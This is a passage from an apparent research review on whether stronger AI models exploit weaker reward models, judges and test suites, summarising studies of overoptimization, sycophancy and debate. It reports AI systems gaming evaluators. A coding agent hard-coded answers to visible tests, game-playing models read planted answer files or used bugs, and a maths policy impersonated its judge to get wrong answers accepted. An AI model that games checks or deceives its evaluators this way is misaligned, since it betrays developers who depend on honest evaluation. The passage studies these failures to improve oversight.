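Later in 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) studied the question in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human rater and supplied the gold score. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results, and then optimized policies against the proxies.

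They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To put the amount of optimization on a scale, they used the KL divergence between the policy before and after. This is the average of

ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

over the outputs y of the optimized policy, where π(y) is the probability that it produces y and π₀(y) is the probability that the original policy does. If every answer the policy now gives has become seven times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 7, or about 1.9. For best-of-n sampling it is simply ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for a thousand samples and 10.0 for sixty thousand.

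The gold score follows a simple curve when d is the square root of this divergence:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start, α reflects how quickly optimization improves the answers, and β reflects how strongly further optimization worsens them. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5, although the proxy score has kept rising. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the value of d at which it occurs. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

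Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, so the formula has support beyond the data used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

Gao and colleagues attribute the later decline mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better because that was true there, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring answers then partly selects for luck, so each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of quality, but quality still rises.

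One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of a hundred described a tornado, and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The top answer of thirty thousand was a pothole, described as a structural vulnerability that lets water in. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on single questions are noisy, but this example is a reminder that the gold scores also come from a model and may be wrong.

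With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, larger proxies were harder to exploit. For both methods, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. More training data for the proxy also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. These results support a positive c in E = a + bP − cR, which both the gap account and the judge account predict.

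To estimate b, the researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, each optimized against a proxy of 12 million. They expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster, but it did not. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. A proxy of 3 billion parameters gave similar results. This proxy was larger than the smaller policy but half the size of the larger one, so the capability gap, measured crudely by size, changed sign between the two policies. The change of sign seems to have made no difference, which fits the judge account.

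The larger policy also moved less far in each step of reinforcement learning, so its peak should have come after more steps. Gao and colleagues suggest a possible reason why extra size did not speed up exploitation. If reinforcement learning mainly reweights answers the policy could already give, a larger policy may only be better at imitating the human demonstrations it started from.

Comparing two policy sizes gives little information about how failures change as the capability gap grows. The researchers call this evidence very preliminary in the forum post that announced the results, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. The design also captures only the failure of the stand-in, not the mistakes that human raters make. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and that their curves may not hold for policies that can.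 Later experiments on creative writing and GSM8K use newer models to compare policy sizes, and also vary the judge.

They also calculated that if developers train a new reward model k times along the way, each as good as the last, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. This result is derived from the fitted curve, not from an experiment, and it should fail when the rounds become very short. But it gives a reason why successive releases might improve even if stronger policies exploit a fixed reward model no less than weaker ones do.

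A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), examined methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold label. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so greater ability seemed to protect against one crude form of exploitation. But because there is no separate reward model, a larger network is both a larger policy and better at modeling the preference data, so the comparison changes P and R together.

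### Sycophancy and size

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a likely result of training on approval. Pessimists could point to early evidence that it grew with model size. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) tested models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, after 0 to 1,000 steps of RLHF. In one kind of question, a user introduces himself as a doctoral student, states his view of a controversy in his field, and asks whether the model agrees. Larger models agreed with the user more often.

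*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same trend in Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by a further 10.0% from there to the 540-billion one. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses, increased sycophancy at every size.

Perez and colleagues trained each policy with a preference model of its own size, so the rater grew with the policy and these results are not good evidence of a positive b. The forum post *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* also points out that their graph shows sycophancy rising steeply with model size but staying much the same at any number of RLHF steps, including zero. Behaviour that is present before feedback training isn't evaluator exploitation by the definition used here. The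 post's own tests found no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models (models before any such training) at any size, so the trend may not hold for base models in general.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the confusion by separating two behaviours. The study followed five families of models through 13 checkpoints, from base model to release. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model after further training. The student's question resembles the first behaviour, because his view is in the prompt from the start. The second is the better candidate for a behaviour that training on approval might teach, but Yao and colleagues compare stages of training, and the early trends with model size do not measure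 it. Opinion questions also have no gold label, so agreement with the user cannot be counted as an error.

### Coding agents and held-out tests

*SpecBench* is the main evidence that stronger models exploit a fixed evaluator less. In each of its 30 tasks, a coding agent must build a complete program from a written specification. The reference programs range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run a visible test suite as often as it likes within its budget. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine features that the specification requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a held-out test would do both in a single query.

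A search program repeatedly prompts the agent for new versions and builds on those that pass more visible tests. The models receive no training on these tasks. The process resembles best-of-n sampling, with the visible tests as the proxy.

Stronger models show a smaller gap between visible and held-out scores, but even theirs can be large. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out measure under each of three search methods. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The worst gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

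Much of this gap probably comes from poor program design rather than exploitation. The researchers read the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from agents that wrote each feature separately and never built the shared parts the features needed to work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. A programmer who had never seen the tests could make the same mistake. The gap may therefore shrink with ability mainly because stronger models are better at building large programs.

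One of the rare exploits occurred when OpenAI's Codex agent was asked to write a C compiler. At one point it wrote a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In the same run it wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to answers the agent had computed in advance with an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search program kept it. A real compiler that passed every test would have scored at least as well, but the agent had not managed to write one.

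Adding visible tests that combined features did not reliably narrow the gap, which fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 on the C compiler. The researchers suggest that such tests help an agent that can do the work and lacks only the signal, but can widen the gap when the work is too hard.

An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, gives reason not to rank models by a general tendency to exploit. It measured how often three frontier models improved a visible score without improving performance in realistic use. On GPU code, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, 84.0%, and GPT-5.1-Codex the lowest, 70.5%. On ten algorithm problems, Claude's rate was lower than GPT-5.1-Codex's (33.3% versus 55.7%), although the uncertainty was large. More search had a clearer effect on the GPU tasks, where the gap between the rates of visible and real success grew from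 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

### Games with planted shortcuts

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation directly instead of inferring it from a gap. They gave a model playing text games access to a simulated file system where they had planted shortcuts. In Wordle, for example, one file contains the secret word, and the game's visible source code has a bug that completes guesses that are too short with letters from that word. A program records each time the model opens the file or uses the bug. In two-player games, the model can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

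Roth and colleagues tested whether harder games lead to more cheating by running five models on three games at five levels of difficulty, ten times each. They cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, increased the disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly, but kept the planted shortcuts the same. The hack rate, the share of runs in which the model used a shortcut, rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. When allowed two guesses at Wordle, one model read the source code, found the bug and planned to exploit it before making a guess.

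Longer games give a model more time to find a shortcut, which may explain part of the rise in cheating. Tower of Hanoi takes at least 127 moves with seven disks, but only 7 with three. Game length cannot explain a rise in Wordle, though, because Wordle gets shorter as it gets harder. Higher stakes don't seem to be the cause. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under greater pressure.

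Roth and colleagues also compared twelve models on 21 games. They reported each model's hack rate and the share of games it won without cheating, a measure of honest skill. The most skilled model by this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won 58.3% of its honest games and had a hack rate of 9.5%. The least skilled, Gemma 4 31B, won 39.6% and had a hack rate of 9.0%. Across all twelve models, the correlation between honest skill and hack rate is 0.33, so more skilled models cheated slightly more, but without Gemma it drops to 0.08.

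The direction of the correlation between honest skill and cheating also varies with the shortcut. Across models, it is 0.39 for the hidden answer file and −0.35 for the bugs, though with twelve models neither is distinguishable from zero. If the difference is real, accidents may explain some of it. Opening a file to look for the answer takes some initiative, but a weaker model may trigger a bug unintentionally, as Roth and colleagues note.

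### Whether difficulty explains the difference

Models may exploit an evaluator when they find it hard to succeed honestly, which would reconcile these results. Harder tasks should then increase exploitation, and stronger models should exploit less because they find the same tasks easier. This would account for both trends in *SpecBench* and for the effect of difficulty in the games. It would also explain why exploitation could persist from one release to the next, if people give stronger models harder work.

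The games provide the better test of the first prediction, because Roth and colleagues changed the difficulty and kept the evaluator the same. In *SpecBench* the evaluator gets weaker as the tasks get longer. Short tasks average about one visible test per 100 lines of reference code, and long tasks about one per 840. Larger gaps on long tasks could therefore come from sparser testing as much as from harder work. A separate case supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of over 900 test programs, all of them valid. On *SpecBench* the compiler scored 14.5 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs.

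The second prediction has less support. If the difficulty of winning honestly determined how often models cheat, the more skilled of the twelve models should have cheated less on the same games, but overall they did not. The measure of skill may hide part of the effect because it excludes games in which a model cheated. If those were the games the model found hardest, the remaining games make models that cheat often look more skilled than they are. A fairer test would give each model games that it wins half the time without cheating. If difficulty alone mattered, hack rates should then be about equal across models.

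Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because exploiting an evaluator also takes ability. Roth and colleagues showed this by varying how hard the Wordle answer file was to reach, from a location named in the instructions to an encrypted file among many decoys. Hack rates fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Two of the five models cheated every time when the instructions gave the location and never when they had to search. A stronger model is better at both honest work and finding shortcuts, so b depends on which skill's effect on reward grows faster. The pessimists assume that the effect of finding shortcuts grows faster.

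It also matters whether honest work can earn the full reward. In *SpecBench* it can, because a correct compiler passes every visible test, so a model capable enough to write one has no need to cheat with a lookup table. In the traffic simulator, stopping on the ramp produced a higher average speed than merging did, so the larger networks gave up a solution that already worked. The difficulty of the task played no part, and more ability only helped them find the behaviour with the higher reward. The reward models of Gao and colleagues are closer to the traffic case, since their scores had no maximum that a good answer could reach.

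If this distinction holds, the form of the ratings should affect the slope. A rater who only accepts or rejects programs caps the reward, so a policy that can reliably write correct programs is under little pressure to learn anything else. When the rater instead picks the better of two answers, there is no cap, and any feature that impresses the rater continues to raise the reward even when both answers are correct. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of rating directly, so this remains a conjecture.

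The comparisons of released models have two further weaknesses. First, both use programs to do the scoring. Unlike a person, a program doesn't get tired, become persuaded or understand less as the work gets more advanced. Its blind spots are fixed, and they may be easier or harder to exploit than a person's. Second, other differences between released models can matter more than ability. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-Codex won almost the same share of their honest games, 52.3% and 52.6%, but their hack rates were 8.5% and 23.3%. A difference that large between equally skilled models must come mostly from something else, such as their training. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, probably differ less in these other ways. The smaller model used the planted bugs more often, as the optimists predict, but the gap between 40% and 28% is only three runs, since each model had 25.

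## Weaker and better-equipped AI judges for the same model

Experimenters can also keep the policy the same and change the rater to estimate c, the effect of the rater's ability. These experiments cannot decide between the gap account and the judge account, but they can show how much a better judge helps. They can also show whether a judge of fixed ability does better with time to reason, a critic's objections, a narrower question or more training data.

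### A mathematics policy under a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. It saw each problem and the policy's visible solution, but not the policy's hidden reasoning, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The researchers sampled eight verdicts per solution and used the fraction that were "correct" as the reward, so six such verdicts gave a reward of 0.75. They had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

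When this judge alone supplied the reward, the reward rose throughout training while the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems soon peaked and then declined. The judge could solve only about two thirds of such problems, but training against it raised the policy's accuracy above that level before the decline.

One puzzle shows how the policy won approval for wrong answers. A boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in that order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, letter 8 is done. How many typing orders are possible after lunch? The policy answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still on the pile. It had assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and gets typed first. But if k of the earlier letters remain, letter 9 can be typed at any of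 k + 1 points in the order or may already be done, which gives 704 orders in all. The policy followed its answer with imagined comments from the judge and from an opponent who could find no flaws. The real judge repeated the solution's steps and accepted the answer.

This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile the judge's visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The gap widened because the policy got better at mathematics while the judge, whose weights were fixed, got worse at checking solutions. But the amount of training was also increasing, so the timing of the decline doesn't show that the gap caused it.

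### How much debate recovered

In the debate version, the same policy acts as both solver and critic. The solver receives a reward of r, and the critic receives 1 − r. Kenton and colleagues train both roles together but would deploy only the solver's first answer, so the critic exists to improve the reward.

With debate, the reward rose less than with the judge alone, and verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly, but it reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there instead of declining. A control run that rewarded verified answers gives an approximate upper bound.

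| Source of reward | Peak validation accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge with debate | 74.74% | 4 |
| Verified answers | 77.30% | 1 |

Debate gained 2.11 percentage points over the judge alone (74.74 − 72.63), and the ceiling is 4.67 points above that baseline (77.30 − 72.63). Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap (2.11/4.67).

This percentage is less certain than the ordering of the three methods because the ceiling comes from a single run. It would be 37% if another run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

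The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues found each run's peak by checking answers, which a developer couldn't do on a task without known answers. That developer would see only the judge's reward rising and have no reason to stop training. Some of the stability may come from the reduced learning rate in the debate runs. A judge-only run at the same rate would show how much.

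### A judge with less room to think

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. They expected this judge to need the debate more, because a judge that cannot work through a problem has to rely on what it reads. Without a critic, the policy exploited the weakened judge very quickly. The judge's assessments were superficial and echoed the policy's reasoning. Some solutions included remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

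A critique slowed the decline in the judge's correlation with the truth, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. Accuracy was also higher with a critique, and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. With both, the policy trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained under the standard judge with a critique alone. The weakened judge's correlation started lower in this comparison but fell at a similar rate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge, apparently because its performance was already holding up.

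The order of the three protocols partly reflects how much the solver was trained at each step. Training on the solver's first answer uses the whole batch without debate, about half with a critique, and about a third with both a critique and a rebuttal. Less training per step would delay exploitation even if the extra turns gave the judge no useful information, but it would not explain the higher accuracy as easily.

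These results support a positive c, but they do not favour either account, because removing the judge's reasoning both reduced its quality and increased the policy's lead over it. The weakened judge also differs from a less capable model because it has the same knowledge as before but less opportunity to use it.

In one variation with the weakened judge, the researchers also changed the policy by instructing the solver to give wrong final answers while convincing the judge that they were right. The solver started with much lower accuracy, then learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions were an easier way to earn reward. With no critic, it exploited the judge more slowly than the ordinary policy did. This slower exploitation doesn't support the gap account, because the instruction changed the policy's behaviour and not its ability. Kenton and colleagues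 attribute the delay to the policy spending the first fifth of training unlearning the instruction.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate rewards the critic for winning, so the critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic exploited the judge's preference for verbose arguments by writing longer and longer critiques, and soon won almost every debate. In a post about the experiment, the researchers report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in such runs. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning still had no length limit.

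The limits stabilised training but did not make the critic honest. When instructed to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. By then it behaved the same way whether it was instructed to be honest or to make the strongest case against the solution. Under the standard judge, it pointed out skipped steps and quibbled over the wording of problems, while under the weakened judge it invented quotations from the solution and wrote its accusations in capitals. When rebuttals were allowed, the solver responded in the same style.

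The 150-word limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The critic often had the relevant knowledge but had difficulty conveying it to the judge. A stronger policy might produce better criticism without making the judge any better at recognising it.

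Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that trained a Qwen3 model in debates over easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy also rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to exploit the weaker judge with spurious objections, and the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why the experimenters had to restrict its reasoning.

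A second reason for the disagreement is that a judge can get worse either by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones. Spurious objections lead it to reject correct answers, which lowers the correlation between verdicts and truth but doesn't reward the solver for errors. Suppose the judge comes to reject 70% of correct solutions and accept 10% of wrong ones. By the formula from *Rate or Fate?*, J is 1 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2. Because J is still positive, a correct solution is more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, and accuracy can keep rising. Kenton and colleagues would count the falling correlation as reward hacking, but it is not evaluator exploitation in the sense used here, because the solver's approval rate has not risen faster than its accuracy. If the critic wins regardless of the solution, J falls to zero and the solver gets no useful training signal, which could explain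 the collapse in the runs without word limits.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues varied the size of the judge and whether it reasoned. Their gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to open-ended instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores, then used the judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps.

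Policies trained by judges that did not reason eventually scored close to the maximum with their own judge, while their scores from the gold evaluator rose and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest did not prevent the fall. Here c is positive for the onset of the fall, but the end of training looks much the same whatever the judge's size. This fits a hypothesis from Kenton and colleagues' post that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it.

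Judges that reasoned did not prevent exploitation, though they seemed to escape this pattern. The gold evaluator's scores for their policies kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then fast. A shorter experiment would have missed the faster rise, which came from the refusal routine that exploited the gold evaluator as well.

Both evaluators may have failed together because of how Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It also shows what happened to the gold scores of the policies trained with that judge.

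| Training judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold evaluator | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold evaluator | 89.3 | Very high |

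The third and fourth judges agree with the gold evaluator almost equally well, but only the policies trained with the fourth scored well with it. Unlike the third, the fourth judge learned to imitate the evaluator's written reasoning. It may have picked up the evaluator's weaknesses along with its standards, so that a trick that worked on the judge also worked on the evaluator. Imitation can't be the full explanation, because the same trick worked on GPT-4.1, whose reasoning no judge had learned to imitate.

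More reasoning made judges harder to exploit in the short run. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reason for about 43, 200 or 980 tokens on average. Policies trained with the 43-token judge reached high rewards faster than those trained with the 200-token judge, and their gold scores suffered more. Kenton and colleagues also found that removing their judge's reasoning sped up exploitation. The policy still exploited their standard judge, which reasoned at length, and they could detect this because mathematics answers are checkable.

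The policies in both studies also learned to write a favourable verdict into their own answers, one by impersonating the judge and the other by adding an assessment of its own refusal. The judge then reads text that the policy has optimized to influence it.

### What the judge sees and what it must decide

Developers can remove that opportunity by hiding the policy's explanation from the judge. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), the judges saw only the question and the text inside the policy's answer tags. In one experiment, the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had made better at reasoning through distillation, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o. On problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest in solving integrals, the judge scored 42% and the policy 50%. After training on the judge's verdicts, the policy averaged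 67%.

Measured by solving accuracy, a weaker judge had trained a better solver, which seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues. But the tasks differ in how easily an answer can be checked. An integral is hard to find but easy to check, because differentiating the answer should give back the original function. A competition answer such as 704 has no such check, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Even with the same two models, checking can therefore be easier than solving for integrals but not for counting puzzles.

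In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, policies trained against the judge alone also improved before they declined. Simonds and colleagues stopped training while their policy was still improving, because of the cost of using GPT-4o, so their run does not show whether a decline would have followed. The contest's qualifying exam has only 20 problems, so a gain of 17 percentage points is between three and four problems. GPT-4o was weaker only at solving integrals. The researchers describe it as the larger model, and found it less sensitive to the wording of its instructions and harder to exploit than the small Qwen judges.

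Their other experiments isolate how the wording of the judge's instructions affects training. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, while a frozen copy of itself judged its answers under one of four versions of the instructions. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every version. Later, under the three less explicit versions, the model in training found answers that fooled the judge, and its true performance suffered. Under the most explicit version, the judge remained reliable, and the model improved by about 20% over its starting performance, as much as it did when a program checked its answers.

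The policy and the judge's underlying model were the same in all four cases, so a gap in general ability cannot explain why only three of them failed. This favours the judge account, if a judge's instructions count as part of its quality. It also shows that developers can sometimes fix a judge by rewriting its instructions. But the researchers found the successful instructions by repeatedly reducing the judge's false acceptances, which they could recognise because Countdown answers can be checked. On tasks where nobody knows the answers, developers would not know which version had failed.

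The form of the question put to the judge can make exploitation worse. Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions and asked for the better one, hoping a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The policy exploited this judge faster than a judge that assessed one solution at a time, even with the number of judgments matched, because the judge chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness. This is some evidence for the conjecture that comparisons create more pressure to exploit than a verdict with a fixed maximum. But the test was preliminary, covered only one task, and changed what the judge had to do as well as the form of the reward.

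### Critics without training

Training is expensive, so some researchers test whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts on answers from models that are already trained. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it decided whether to agree, and a weaker model from the same family then judged the answer. Unlike the critic in Kenton and colleagues' training, the second copy was not required to object and had no incentive to. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

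The researchers scored verdicts by macro-F1, the average of two scores that each combine precision and recall, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. For one of the three, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge received simpler instructions. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

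Debate helped the pairs whose critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could unaided. In the two pairs that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The difference in solving ability did not predict which pairs would benefit. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%, yet debate helped this pair, while the two pairs that gained nothing were much closer in ability. The judges in those two pairs also did less of their own checking once a critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20b reached a correct verdict, it had done its own verification in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. All the failures occurred in weaker pairs, so five pairs are too few to separate these explanations from general ability.

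An updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and finds that debate beats consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. It also makes these gains look less secure. When gpt-oss-20b judged mathematics, it scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the proposed answer. Debate avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy but did not improve on showing the answer alone. In the logic and programming cases where debate beat consultancy, it also beat showing the answer alone.

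One commenter objected that macro-F1 favours a judge that divides its verdicts evenly, so debate might score better just by making judges less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues calculated that, for their main programming pair, this effect would produce a difference of about one point if the judges guessed at random. They had observed a difference of 14 points. They are more concerned that the judges may simply copy the critic. The judge in that pair had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, though some of the drop may occur because the problems critics get wrong are harder.

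If judges mostly copy their critics, results from finished models are weak evidence about what happens during training. An untrained critic that is free to agree has no incentive to mislead, so a judge that copies it becomes about as accurate as the critic. Once training rewards the critic for winning, copying it becomes a weakness, the same one that Kenton and colleagues had to contain with word limits.

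The studies' results also differ on whether weaker judges benefit more from debate. In Kenton and colleagues' training, the weakened judge gained most from extra rounds, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that judges below a certain level of ability gained least. Both results can hold if the judges were weak in different ways. The first judge was a capable model that was no longer given room to reason, and a debate could supply the reasoning. The weakest judges in the second study made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check an argument, so they couldn't make use of more argument.

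A similar difference may explain why rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests but helped the weakened judge during training. Untrained critics rarely bluff, so a rebuttal has little to expose until training makes bluffs common. It is less clear whether the critic must be trained at all. Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. But they also cite a simulation of debate training with best-of-n sampling, where a critic helped and optimizing it added little. Sampling can only select critiques the model would already write, so it may miss both the skill and the tricks a critic learns in training.

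### What more ratings buy

Optimists also hope that more data will fix the rater. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much a reward model gains from additional preference comparisons. In their formula, performance grows in proportion to

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence budget, the KL divergence that the developers allow between the trained policy and the original. Performance here means the gain in gold reward over the original policy.

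The logarithm comes from the difficulty of finding exceptional answers. Suppose that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is then about σ√(2 ln m) better than average, so each further improvement takes many more candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. If p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, no policy can gain more than

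σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The divergence budget sets a similar limit. Choosing the best of N samples produces a divergence of about ln N, so a budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also prove that comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, which ranks them all, can come within a constant factor of this bound.

While M is the lower limit, doubling performance means doubling √(log M). That requires quadrupling log M, which takes M⁴ comparisons. A developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion, along with a divergence budget large enough for the policy to use the extra information. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, should raise performance by only about 40%.

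The researchers tested the formula over this range. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold labels and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized against each small model with best-of-n sampling, using up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score. The curve a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels. It still fitted well when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

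The fourth-power figure is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns. It assumes that a, a free constant in the fitted curve, is zero. A curve in log M without the square root also fits almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model against 99.2%. Under that curve, with no constant, doubling performance would require only M² comparisons, or 360,000 for the developer who has 600. Tests on the larger reward models favour the square root, however. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their results don't separate the benefit of more ratings from the benefit of more varied prompts. They did not train any policies.

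The theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers are good. In practice, they can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs, so there is still some room for optimism. The formula does not cover this case, and Aouad and colleagues leave it to future work.

More training problems may also help, even with the same judge. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, the policy was less accurate on new problems and learned to exploit the judge faster. They suggest that one trick can fool the judge on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, adding problems would help honest performance more than it helps exploitation.

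This hope is limited because the 70-billion-parameter model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Its preferences were therefore correct by definition, apart from random noise, which averages out as comparisons accumulate. More comparisons do not remove a rater's systematic mistakes. If raters never test programs on lists of negative numbers, a reward model trained on a billion of their judgments will give the zero-start program a high score more reliably than one trained on a thousand.

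## Experiments that vary the model and the judge together

Most experiments estimate either b or c in E = a + bP − cR. Comparing the two coefficients requires a crossed design, with several policies and several judges in the same experiment. Few experiments do this. The closest one, on school mathematics, favours the judge account but barely covers judges weaker than the policy.

### Why the gap cannot vary on its own

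Because the gap is P − R, an experiment cannot change it without changing P or R, and an analysis cannot estimate an effect of the gap separate from the effects of P and R.

Suppose the data show that E = a + P − 4R. One analyst could describe this as a gap effect of 1 plus a separate judge effect of 3:

E = a + (P − R) − 3R.

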